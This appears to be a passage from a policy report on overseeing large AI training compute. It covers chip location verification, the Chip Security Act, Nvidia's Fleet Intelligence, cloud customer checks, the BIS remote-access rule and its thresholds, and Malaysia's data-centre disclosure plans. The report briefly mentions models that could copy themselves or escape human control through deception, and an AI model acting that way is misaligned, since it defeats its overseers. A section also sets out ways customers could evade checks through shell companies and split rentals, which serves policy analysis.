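A less prominent clause of the amendment would probably be the most useful to a safety overseer. It would allow, but not require, the Secretary to keep a record of covered chips, including each chip's location and current user, and to demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, makes, sells or transports exported chips. This would be the registry that Avellar and Grunewald want, and it would have a basis in statute, unlike the chip counts in the AI Diffusion Rule.

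The amendment also states that it does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch (which could shut a chip down remotely), to require physical changes to a chip for location verification, or to apply the amendment's requirements to chips in the United States.

MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its defence bill 219 to 206 on 22 July, while the Senate's version stalled after a vote to open debate failed 50 to 46. By 11 November the Senate version included the Chip Security Act and two related bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had discussed the measures with legislators without endorsing them.

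Pressure for new controls grew in November after reports about Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In early December, *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, in The Business Times, still described the Chip Security Act as a proposal. Rehman expected the final text of the defence bill that month.

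### Security, feasibility and trust

Nvidia has opposed a mandate under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In *The Chip Security Act*, CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". This claim is too strong, because the passage the fund cites says only that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch. It does not forbid one, and Huizenga's amendment leaves the Secretary's other enforcement powers intact.

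The fund is right about the method itself. A landmark server only measures how long a chip takes to reply, so it cannot control the chip or read the owner's data. Security specialists cited in TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* say developers can build location verification without compromising the chip or the customer's confidentiality. Any new firmware can still contain mistakes, and the amendment would have officials examine whether stronger mechanisms introduced new vulnerabilities.

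Critics can also point to the later uses that some supporters hope for. IAPS suggests that regulators could one day combine location data with other on-chip features to slow or lock chips that are misbehaving or in restricted places. Such features are part of proposals for licensing chips after sale. Foreign buyers, and Chinese regulators who have already questioned Nvidia about backdoors, might therefore worry about future firmware updates as well as this one. A law prohibiting remote shutdown would address that worry better than a clause saying that Congress had not asked for it.

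Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association, which calls the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The claim of infeasibility is hard to defend, since Nvidia sells chips with suitable keys and has built its own location service. The objection that the mechanisms are untested has more substance, because a rudimentary prototype shows that the timing works but not how the system would cope with well-funded smugglers who had months to study it. Offline data centres are also a practical problem, which supporters of the bill rely on the audit option to solve.

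Some objections concern trust in American products more than the technology. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to track chips, but argues that a government mandate would make buyers doubt the security and privacy of American technology. The Townhall article, whose author voted in Congress in 1998 for strict export rules on satellites, says foreign manufacturers responded to those rules by selling satellites without American parts. He fears customers will similarly turn away from American AI chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

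The satellite case is a fair warning but an imperfect parallel. Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, whereas the Chip Security Act would add a location check to chips that exporters could keep selling. The Huawei figures cover sales inside China, where American export controls already restrict Huawei's competitors, so they don't show that buyers elsewhere would reject a chip because it answers pings.

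Verification could also help American exporters. IAPS argues that it would reduce the need to ban exports to whole countries or require licences for them. The June amendment would have the Secretary recommend where controls could be loosened for chips with security mechanisms. A buyer in Malaysia might well accept a timed signal in exchange for a quicker licence. Without such a benefit, the objection about trust is stronger because verification only inconveniences the buyer.

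### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In late 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence as optional software for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. The customer installs a program that collects data about the chips and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. TRT World reported at the time that the software estimated a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. According to Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, the program is open source and cannot disable a chip. Jacobs thought it would do little against smuggling, because an operator with something to hide could decline to install it.

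Nvidia reduced that weakness in two steps. In November 2026 it reportedly required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. Participation otherwise remained voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* explains. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in AI computing) based outside the United States to use the tool.

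CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that providers will use the tool to confirm the identity and location of their chips during BIS audits, and that Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery. The company says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia announced the measures the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Congress behind closed doors. The Business Times reports that he conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, but maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

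Nvidia left out much of what an overseer would need to know. It gave no start date for the requirement and no exact method for checking location during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia disclosed no penalties for customers who don't comply. The tool works with Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but provides cryptographic attestation only for the last two. The H100 is a Hopper chip, so evidence about the many H100s already in use would be weaker.

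TecnoAndroid also observes that the figure of 100,000 covered GPUs shows how widely customers have adopted the tool, not how well it detects diversion. The owners who installed it voluntarily presumably had the least to hide. The requirement for neoclouds will be a harder test, and perhaps the first large-scale test on customers who did not volunteer.

Nvidia earns money from the customers it is checking, and it can change or drop its own requirement at any time. An overseer would therefore want access to the raw timings, or landmark servers of its own, before treating Nvidia's word as evidence. Still, a later law could build on the working system that Nvidia has already paid for and persuaded customers to install.

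### The chips an overseer would still miss

With landmarks and a registry in place, an overseer could get regular, fairly cheap evidence of which region each participating chip was running in. Because every chip signs with its own key, the number of different signatures would also give a minimum count of the working chips in that region. The true number could be higher, since chips that never reply would not be counted.

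The count also would not show whether 20,000 chips were in a single cluster or in ten unconnected buildings around Johor. Only the cluster could use all of them efficiently for one large training run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats verifying how chips are connected as a separate function from verifying their location.

The largest omission is legal, since neither the June amendment nor Nvidia's requirement would make the owner of a chip in Ohio take part, even though the chip could respond to a landmark as easily as one in Malaysia. An American company with a large cluster in Malaysia might satisfy the amendment by periodically stating that all its chips were accounted for, and it would not have to do even that if the cluster were in Ohio.

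Chips from other manufacturers would also be missing. Huawei's accelerators don't carry Nvidia's keys, and those made and sold inside China never go through an American export process. Tracking them would require the cooperation of Huawei or the Chinese government. Huawei shipped 572,000 in six months, which is already too many to ignore, although the count alone doesn't measure how much computing power they supply.

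Location verification also doesn't work on chips without a network connection, and the developers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to disconnect them. A secret training run needs fast links inside the building but no connection to the outside. Finding it would require an inspector, a return request or an outside clue such as the building's electricity use.

A chip's location also does not reveal what it is computing. Fleet Intelligence collects data on how busy chips are and how they exchange information, which might give some idea of their work, but Nvidia has offered only the chips' identity and location for BIS audits. A company in Beijing could rent a chip in Johor without changing the delay between the chip and its landmark, so a location check would not detect the rental.

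## Identifying the users: customer checks by cloud providers

A cloud provider can detect a customer in Beijing that a landmark server would miss, because the provider signs the contract, opens the account and sends the bills. But it may not know who the customer is. When the Commerce Department asked in 2021 what information providers collect before opening an account, companies described no common practice beyond collecting an email address and a means of payment.

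American officials have since tried twice to make cloud providers learn more about their customers. In 2024 they proposed identity checks aimed mainly at foreign hackers, and in November 2026 they imposed checks aimed at companies that fail the headquarters test. AI safety researchers wanted checks on anyone training a very capable model.

### The 2024 proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) describes how foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to others. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for cloud customers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 extended this effort to the training of AI models.

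The proposal covered American companies that sell infrastructure as a service, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) describes as remote access to servers, storage and networking. They would have had three main duties:

- **Identity checks.** Each provider would run a Customer Identification Program to verify its foreign customers and keep records of them. Mayer Brown (2024) compares this to the programmes that banks have had for many years.
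- **Resellers.** Some foreign companies buy American cloud capacity and sell it on. The American provider would have to ensure that they verified their own customers to a minimum standard.
- **Training reports.** A provider would have to tell the department when it knew that a deal could let a foreign customer train a large AI model that might be useful for malicious cyber activity. The report would at least identify the customer and the training run. Foreign resellers would report through their American supplier, which would have to cut off any that refused.

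The department could also order providers to block or restrict accounts linked to particular foreign hackers, or to countries where many foreign hackers operated.

Officials interpreted malicious cyber activity broadly. The examples in Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer Other Requirements for IaaS Providers* include finding software vulnerabilities, choosing targets and spreading disinformation. A capable general-purpose model can help with all of these, so the definition could have covered every sufficiently large model, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* pointed out. The Commerce Secretary was to set the technical conditions. Until then, Biden's order used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a minimum cluster size.

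This would have been useful to a safety overseer, because the reports would have covered British and Japanese developers renting enough American compute as well as Chinese ones, though not American developers.

The proposal's status is unclear. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, including its instruction to collect training reports, but the identity checks were based separately on the order Trump had signed in 2021. An overseer could borrow from the proposal's text but should not assume that any provider has to follow it.

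### Checks proposed for safety

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had already proposed customer checks for a broader purpose in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Under their proposal, the US government would require providers to check customers who rented enough compute to develop frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers, and officials would adjust the compute threshold as the technology changed.

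Egan and Heim wanted to close the rental gap in export controls and to give officials early warning of sudden or worrying advances in AI. In such a scheme, a customer comes to the provider's attention because of the amount of compute involved, and the customer's country is only one part of the risk. They also saw an advantage in regulating rentals, because a provider can suspend a customer's access at any time, whereas a government can do little about a chip that a company has already sold.

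In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and other colleagues gave providers a larger role. Besides securing their systems and keeping records, providers would verify some of what customers do and act against those who break the rules. The 2024 proposal included record-keeping but did not require providers to find out whether a developer had tested its model or could control it.

### The guidance of May 2025

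When BIS suspended the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it issued a policy statement about cloud companies that train models for customers from China and other D:5 countries. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the statement made supplying advanced chips for such work a warning sign, because the model might help with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained a model capable of supporting such uses risked being added to the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods.

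The guidance also directed exporters to look closely at data centres of more than 10 megawatts. Ten megawatts is enough to run about 7,000 H100s, assuming each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling.

This statement was closer to safety oversight than the rule that followed in one respect, because it required a supplier to consider what the finished model might do. That is hard for a chip seller to judge, since a general-purpose model that writes software can also help an intelligence service, and the seller is unlikely to see the model before deciding on the shipment. In November 2026 BIS chose two conditions that a seller could check more easily, the location of the customer's headquarters and the amount of compute.

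### How the remote-access rule works

Suppose a server builder wants to sell 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Germany. Under the remote-access rule, the builder must first find out who the data centre's customers are. It needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies that fail the headquarters test. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that this is or will be the case.

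National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes the seller's new duty as knowing the customer's customers. BIS expects the seller to obtain information about how the data centre checks its own customers and be able to produce it on request. The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership and control, so that a Chinese company cannot avoid them by reorganising or spinning off a subsidiary. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

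Suppose the German data centre reports a Dutch customer whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. The customer rents 500 H100s in Frankfurt and will rent 300 more at a site in Poland. If the two sites share work as a single pool, they are "linked data centres" and the seller must add their capacity together. The total is about 12.7 million TPP, so the sale needs a licence. No licence exception is available, and BIS decides case by case.

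The seller must also look beyond the customer named in the contract. A French company may rent chips to train a model for a Chinese company, or supply its finished models to one. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS counts both arrangements as access "for" the Chinese company if the exporter has reason to know of them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in group D:5, but National Law Review counts 22, so the list of restricted countries needs checking against the EAR.

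The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre has no restricted customers when the chips arrive but takes on a large one a year later, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its permission. WilmerHale notes that this applies to whoever has the chips, including operators that had no part in importing them and those with an American parent company. A seller that ships without a licence must therefore warn the buyer about later changes.

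Data centres that already served restricted customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence. WilmerHale notes that BIS calls the services concerned "significant" without defining the word, although it appears to mean 12 million TPP.

BIS also announced a broad reading of its 2023 licence requirement for chips supplied "for" a company that fails the headquarters test. BIS now says the requirement has always covered data centres where such a company uses more than half of the total compute. A data centre that rents 400 of its 600 H100s to a Chinese company is well below 12 million TPP but still falls under the 2023 requirement.

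Companies had good reason to think otherwise. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that the EAR did not cover renting. BIS now encourages companies that broke the 2023 requirement, as BIS interprets it, to report themselves. Lawyers dispute whether BIS has the authority for all of this.

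### Recommender systems and the five countries

A Chinese shopping site can still rent more than 12 million TPP abroad without a licence if it uses the compute only to choose which products to show its visitors. This exclusion covers systems that rank, filter or suggest existing content, but not anything that generates text, images, sound, video or software. To use the exclusion, the supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much compute the customer gets and what checks the supplier made.

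Katten found that the rule's introduction appears to contradict the exclusion. It says that data centres serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence, which would leave little of the exclusion in effect. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exclusion is available before relying on it.

BIS added a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. The requirement applies no matter how small the data centre's Chinese business is. When deciding on applications, BIS considers American security interests, how well the country runs its own export controls and how far it cooperates on enforcement, according to National Law Review (2026).

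The exemption for American companies depends on monthly shipment reports. Holland & Knight adds that BIS imposed a licence requirement on the United Arab Emirates, except for deals that involve only certain preapproved companies.

The five-country licences could be of limited help to a safety overseer, because the government learns about a planned data centre from the application, before the chips arrive. But BIS chose the countries for their smuggling risk, so the requirement doesn't cover a laboratory that trains a dangerous model in a country such as Norway.

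### What 12 million TPP amounts to

National Law Review gives the H100 a TPP of 15,832, so 757 chips are just below the limit and 758 just above it. At 16 bits, an H100's peak is about 989 trillion FLOP per second, or 989 teraFLOP/s. A training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. In 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds, 758 chips would then perform

758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

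This is about one forty-third of 10^26 FLOP, the figure in Biden's order. A customer would have to keep the 758 chips busy for more than ten years to reach it. To reach it in 90 days, the customer would need about 32,500 H100s.

BIS has therefore set a strict size limit. It takes fewer of the newer chips to exceed it, for example 334 of Nvidia's B200s, 223 B300s or four racks of the GB300 system. The limit is also less than half the AI Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance for small orders.

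A Canadian company, by contrast, could rent 32,500 H100s in Norway and complete a 10^26 FLOP run in three months. Neither the company nor its provider would need a licence under the new control unless the company was working for a restricted company or supplying models to one.

The threshold also measures capacity at one time, regardless of how long the customer uses it. A Chinese company that rented 757 H100s for three years could do about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly three times the European threshold, without triggering the 12 million TPP test. Renting 10,000 H100s for a week would trigger it, although they could do less than a tenth as much computation. BIS may prefer a capacity limit because a supplier can check it before delivery. An overseer interested in large training runs would also need to know the total computation.

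### Getting round the checks

Chinese companies had little reason to hide their identity while renting cloud computing power was legal, or was at least thought to be. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. If he was right, these providers knew who their customer was and would have learned nothing new from an identity check. Now that a famous name can trigger a licence requirement, some customers will have a reason to rent under a different name.

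The simplest way to get around a cloud provider's customer checks is to use a shell company. Its registration documents may be genuine and show a Singaporean director and owner, while the money and the engineers come from China. A provider that checks only the documents will probably approve it.

The company's behaviour is harder to disguise. It may be a few weeks old, have no product and no obvious use for 3,000 chips, and pay from another company's account. Its engineers may log in from Beijing, or through servers that hide the engineers' location. These signs don't prove Chinese control, but together they would give the provider good reason to ask more questions.

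When computing power is resold, the provider may not know who uses it. The German data centre may know only that a broker in Dubai has rented 5,000 H100s, and the broker may know only another broker. The presumption of knowledge helps here. A data centre with a chain of unnamed customers can't provide the information BIS wants, so a supplier who ships without resolving the problem takes a legal risk. A false list of customers is harder to catch, because someone would have to contact the supposed users and compare what they say they rented with what the broker bought.

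A customer can also divide its work among providers. Suppose a Chinese parent company has four subsidiaries, and each rents 700 H100s from a different, unrelated provider. Each provider supplies 11.1 million TPP, just below the limit, but the parent gets 44.3 million in total. If the parent then connects the sites, they might count as linked data centres, but each provider would see only its own 700 chips and some unusually heavy traffic to an outside address. The pattern would be obvious only to someone who could compare the four providers' records of who owns their customers.

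Some of the companies that responded to BIS in 2021 doubted that identity checks would stop skilled attackers. This objection is strong for hackers, who may need only one cheap server and a stolen credit card, but weaker for large training runs. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 758 H100s cost about $3.3 million for 90 days, and a 10^26 FLOP run costs about $140 million. A customer spending that much needs bank accounts, contracts and a technical staff, all of which leave records.

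Cloud providers still have reasons not to investigate their customers thoroughly. A provider loses a large contract if its questions reveal that the customer has a restricted parent company, and it has a defence if the customer gave a false but credible answer. Random audits by officials would reduce the temptation to ask as little as possible.

### Privacy and cost

Most of the companies that discussed costs in 2021 expected identity checks to be expensive. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that some providers would face new costs and said its standards took account of a provider's size, complexity and risks. A provider could also get an exemption by showing that it followed approved practices against abuse. Some respondents objected to any exemptions because hackers could still use an exempt provider.

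Companies worried that the checks would conflict with European and Californian data protection law. BIS replied that the information was either not protected by those laws or covered by exemptions. That reply would give a provider little help in defending itself before a European regulator. The 2021 order did at least require limits on outsiders' access to the records.

Both problems would be smaller if checks began at a high compute threshold. The 2024 identity checks would have applied to foreign customers with ordinary accounts, including individuals who wanted to host a website. A safety check that began at several thousand H100s would apply to few customers, nearly all of them companies, and the main facts to verify would be about corporate ownership.

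Protecting commercial secrets is a more serious problem under the November 2026 rule. A data centre has to give its chip supplier information about customer checks, and the supplier may also do business with the data centre's rivals. A safety regulator could avoid this problem by having data centres report to it directly. The supplier would then need only confirmation that the data centre had filed its report.

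Respondents also warned in 2021 that the power to block foreign accounts would send customers to foreign providers. The remote-access rule limits how far customers can avoid restrictions by moving, because it applies to chips under American export controls in any foreign data centre, whoever runs it. A customer could still move to a provider that uses Chinese chips.

### Records to reuse and questions to add

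A safety regulator could use the ownership records. A data centre has to check every customer to find those that fail the headquarters test, so it should learn the ultimate parent of a French customer as well as a Chinese one. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists other questions companies must now consider, including who ultimately benefits from the computing and whether its use has changed since installation.

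Katten advises data centres to add up the compute they provide to each group of related customers across linked sites, and to write audit and suspension rights into their contracts. A regulator could require data centres to do both for every large customer. It could also extend the filing for recommender systems, which already gives BIS the customer's name, the amount of compute and a claim about its use.

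However, most of these records stay with the companies. BIS receives them if it asks, if someone applies for a licence, or if a supplier claims an exclusion. A regulator would need the power to collect them routinely, and to collect data on the amount of compute provided to customers from every country.

It would then have to ask the developer questions that export officials have had no need to ask:

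- How much compute will the whole training run use, including compute from other providers?
- Which dangerous capabilities will the developer test for, and at what points during training?
- Who can stop the run, and what result would make them do it?
- How will the developer protect the finished weights?

BIS's approach to customers who refuse to answer questions would be worth keeping. A developer that refused to answer would not get the compute, just as suppliers now take a risk if they ship chips to a data centre that refuses to describe its customers. The regulator could insist on an answer without first proving that the model was dangerous.

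Customer checks would still miss two large groups. The remote-access rule does not apply to data centres inside the United States, where most of the largest AI systems were in January 2025, according to Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant who spoke to ChinaTalk. And a developer that trains on its own chips, as Google does, has no outside provider to check it, so a regulator would have to ask it the same questions directly.

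## Counting capacity: reports from data centres and developers

A cloud provider knows how much computing power it rents to each customer, but not what the customer rents elsewhere or runs on its own chips. To calculate the total, an overseer would need reports from the companies that own large clusters and from those that train large models. In September 2024 BIS proposed to collect both kinds of report from American companies every quarter.

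### The quarterly reports proposed in 2024

The proposal, printed in the Federal Register (2024), did not depend on exports. It covered US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations set up under American law, including their foreign branches. A laboratory in California that trained on its own chips would have had to report, although neither export licences nor customer checks reach it. Two activities would have triggered the duty, whether under way or planned for the next six months:

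- running a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, building or holding a cluster with a theoretical peak of more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training, if its machines share network links faster than 300 gigabits per second.

The peak had to leave out sparsity, a way of skipping calculations with zeros that lets manufacturers advertise higher speeds. BIS did not say how many bits long the numbers should be, and this makes a large difference to the count of chips. An H100's 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion operations a second doubles with 8-bit numbers:

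- at 16 bits, 10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 H100s;
- at 8 bits, 10^20 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500 H100s.

Even the smaller figure is about 67 times the limit in the remote-access rule. At 16-bit precision and 40 per cent of peak performance, a cluster of 101,000 H100s would finish a 10^26 run in about 29 days. A cluster of 25,000 would need about 117 days, and the developer would have had to report that run even though the owner would not have had to report the cluster.

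Companies would have notified BIS by the middle of January, April, July and October. BIS would then have sent each company questions, to be answered within 30 days, on at least these subjects:

- current and planned training, and how the company protected it from interference;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of any red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what the company did about them;
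- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security.

The executive order behind the proposal also required owners to report the location and total computing power of each large cluster.

The reports BIS proposed were much closer to safety oversight than anything in the export rules. BIS wanted to know whether tests had shown that a model could help people make biological weapons, exploit software flaws or copy itself. Its definition of the models concerned included those that could escape human control through deception. BIS justified the reports mainly by the defence industry's need to know what models were available and whether they were reliable, but a safety overseer could have used the same answers. The proposal's main weakness is that it would not have required developers to run any tests, or to stop training after a bad result.

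The reporting burden would have been small. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on it. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or eight weeks' work for one person.

The executive order revoked in January 2025 had set the original thresholds and instructed BIS to collect reports. Its revocation left in place the defence-production statute on which BIS had also relied. The proposal's formal status since then is unclear. A proposal imposes no duties by itself, so an overseer should not count on receiving these reports. BIS did collect similar information once, through a compulsory survey that it sent to developers in January 2024.

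### Monthly shipment reports

The remote-access rule created a reporting duty that is in force, but it covers chip shipments rather than training runs. The licence exemption for American companies in Malaysia and the four other high-risk countries applies only if BIS receives a report by the first business day of the following month. The National Law Review lists the fields the report must include.

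| Field | What an overseer could learn about a training run |
|---|---|
| Parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents | Which corporate group receives the chips, but not who may rent them later |
| Ultimate destination and any additional end users | Where the chips are supposed to go, and any other users known at the time |
| Export classification, down to the paragraph | Which control applies to the item |
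| Product name and stock code | The exact product, from which an engineer can look up its memory and network links |
| TPP | The product's peak speed |
| Quantity | Together with TPP, the most capacity the shipment can add |
| Transaction date | Roughly when the chips could start work |

Suppose an American company sends 10,000 H100s to Johor every month for five months. An overseer who added up the shipments would learn that the company had 50,000 new chips there, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in about 58 days. The overseer could learn this before the run starts, because the chips have to arrive first. But the overseer would not learn whether the chips were in one cluster, or whether the company would use them to train models or to answer requests from users of a finished model.

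Shipment records also become less accurate over time, because a chip that has broken or moved elsewhere stays in the total. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's export records show cumulative shipments, not what is on site today, and that its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. The Data Center Validated End User programme did require them, along with half-yearly reports, but BIS ended it in November 2026.

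The monthly reports, together with licence applications from companies headquartered elsewhere, could give BIS a fairly complete record of lawful new shipments to these five countries, except those made under the few remaining licence exceptions. But the same American company could install 50,000 chips in Norway or Ohio without anyone filing a monthly report.

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

A country can ask the data centres on its territory for information that chip sellers don't have. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 the country's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, described a plan to make data centres disclose who operates them, where they are and how many GPUs they bring into the country. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), which draws on the state news agency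 Bernama, adds electricity use to the list. The government expects to put a data-centre bill before Parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

Malaysia is starting with very little information. It has approved 117 data-centre projects, and 55 are operating. Johari said on 12 November that some tenants had imported chips and re-exported them. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that six days later he said Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports and wanted to see the shipping manifests before accusing anyone. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he told Parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", and said he had asked Washington for a list.

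The first monthly reports under the remote-access rule were due that same day, so BIS should have had at least a partial list, covering American companies that had received chips without a licence since 19 November. Sharing it with Malaysia would take little effort. The list would not help with chips that arrived earlier, so Malaysia would need older export records or an inventory at each site for those.

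Many data centre operators are colocation companies, which rent space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own machines. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research quoted by The Straits Times, says such operators may know little about who ultimately uses the chips, and that confidentiality agreements bind most data centres. He recommends a secure reporting channel that would let officials identify affected sites without exposing commercial secrets. An overseer would also need reports from the customers, since they own the machines.

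The electricity figures would provide a rough check on the chip counts. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* argues that officials cannot work out the number of chips from power use alone. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the newer B200 at 1,000 watts, though neither necessarily draws its full rating. Chips drawing 10 megawatts at full power could be about 14,300 H100s or 10,000 B200s. The B200s' combined peak performance would equal that of about 22,700 H100s, so the same electricity could mean nearly 60 per cent more computing power. Processors, storage, networking and cooling also use electricity, which adds to the uncertainty.

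A large mismatch between declared chips and power use could still be useful. Ten thousand H100s should use about 7 megawatts at full load. If a site that declared them never draws more than 1 megawatt, most of the chips are idle, not yet installed or somewhere else. Malaysia also plans to bill data centres for power they reserve but don't use, which would make an empty building a more expensive cover for smuggling.

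A safety overseer would worry about the opposite mismatch, where a site uses far more power than its declared chips could need. Malaysia's plan will require operators to declare only GPUs that are subject to US export controls, so the extra power might be going to Chinese chips that nobody has to report. That limit is reasonable for a government trying to satisfy Washington. But a large training run on Huawei chips in Johor would matter just as much for safety, and overseers couldn't detect it from the number of declared GPUs.

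Johari has offered to confirm information for the US authorities when they ask. According to Tom's Hardware, he has not said whether operators must disclose chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials will inspect the sites. Without serial numbers, an official could not tell whether 5,000 chips at one site were the same 5,000 that another site had declared a month earlier.

### Working out a customer's compute

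Neither the shipment reports nor the Malaysian disclosures would cover individual training runs. An overseer could estimate the largest possible run from the number of chips, but could make a better estimate with records of how customers used them. Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits", in which cloud providers calculate how much computation each customer's rented chips performed and report the totals to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year.

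The provider begins with its billing records and its logs of which chips it allocated to whom. It then uses this formula:

compute in FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve while active, not the share of time they are active. A chip can be active all day and achieve only 40 per cent of its peak speed, because it has to wait for data from memory or other chips.

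Suppose a customer rents 24,000 H100s for 120 days. After breakdowns and restarts, the chips are active for 110 days, or 9,504,000 seconds. The provider cannot measure utilisation, so it assumes 40 per cent:

9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 × 9,504,000 × 24,000 ≈ 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 10 per cent below a threshold of 10^26. If the customer's engineers achieved 45 per cent, the total was about 1.02 × 10^26, over the threshold. At 35 per cent it was 7.9 × 10^25. The run crosses the threshold at about 44 per cent, so an error of five percentage points in the provider's estimate could put it on the wrong side. A fixed assumption also favours the most skilled developers, who get more work out of each chip and are more likely to be training a frontier model.

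The assumed peak speed can cause an even larger error. If the customer trained with 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, the total was about 1.8 × 10^26, twice the provider's estimate. The provider may be unable to tell which number format the customer used.

The number of chips and the time are easier to establish, because the customer has paid for them. A regulator could therefore set the reporting trigger in chip-hours, low enough to catch runs that use the chips efficiently. At 50 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 56 million H100-hours. The customer in this example used about 63 million, so it would have to report. It could then show the regulator its measured utilisation and numerical precision, so the regulator would not have to rely on the provider's assumption.

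A customer's total may also be larger than any single run because it can include several small models, failed experiments and the work of serving a finished model to the public. If the customer divided the run between two providers, each would report only 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, less than the whole run used. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers share information through a common platform, as banks do to detect fraud. They rate the audits' effectiveness as medium, meaning that a sophisticated customer could get round them.

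Half-yearly reports can also come too late. A run of 110 days can begin and end between two of them, so an overseer might learn of a dangerous model only after the developer had finished it. Under the 2024 proposal, BIS should have heard about the run before it began. An overseer could use the developer's plan to learn of a run in advance and the provider's records to check whether the developer had described it honestly.

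### How much outsiders can find without reports

An owner can leave an entire data centre out of its reports, so an overseer also needs other ways of finding chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, has tested what outsiders can learn from permits, company documents and satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has located facilities holding about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15 per cent.

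Epoch AI looked only for large, visible facilities, so outsiders could find more than 15 per cent. But it traced 15.7 million chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China. The rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

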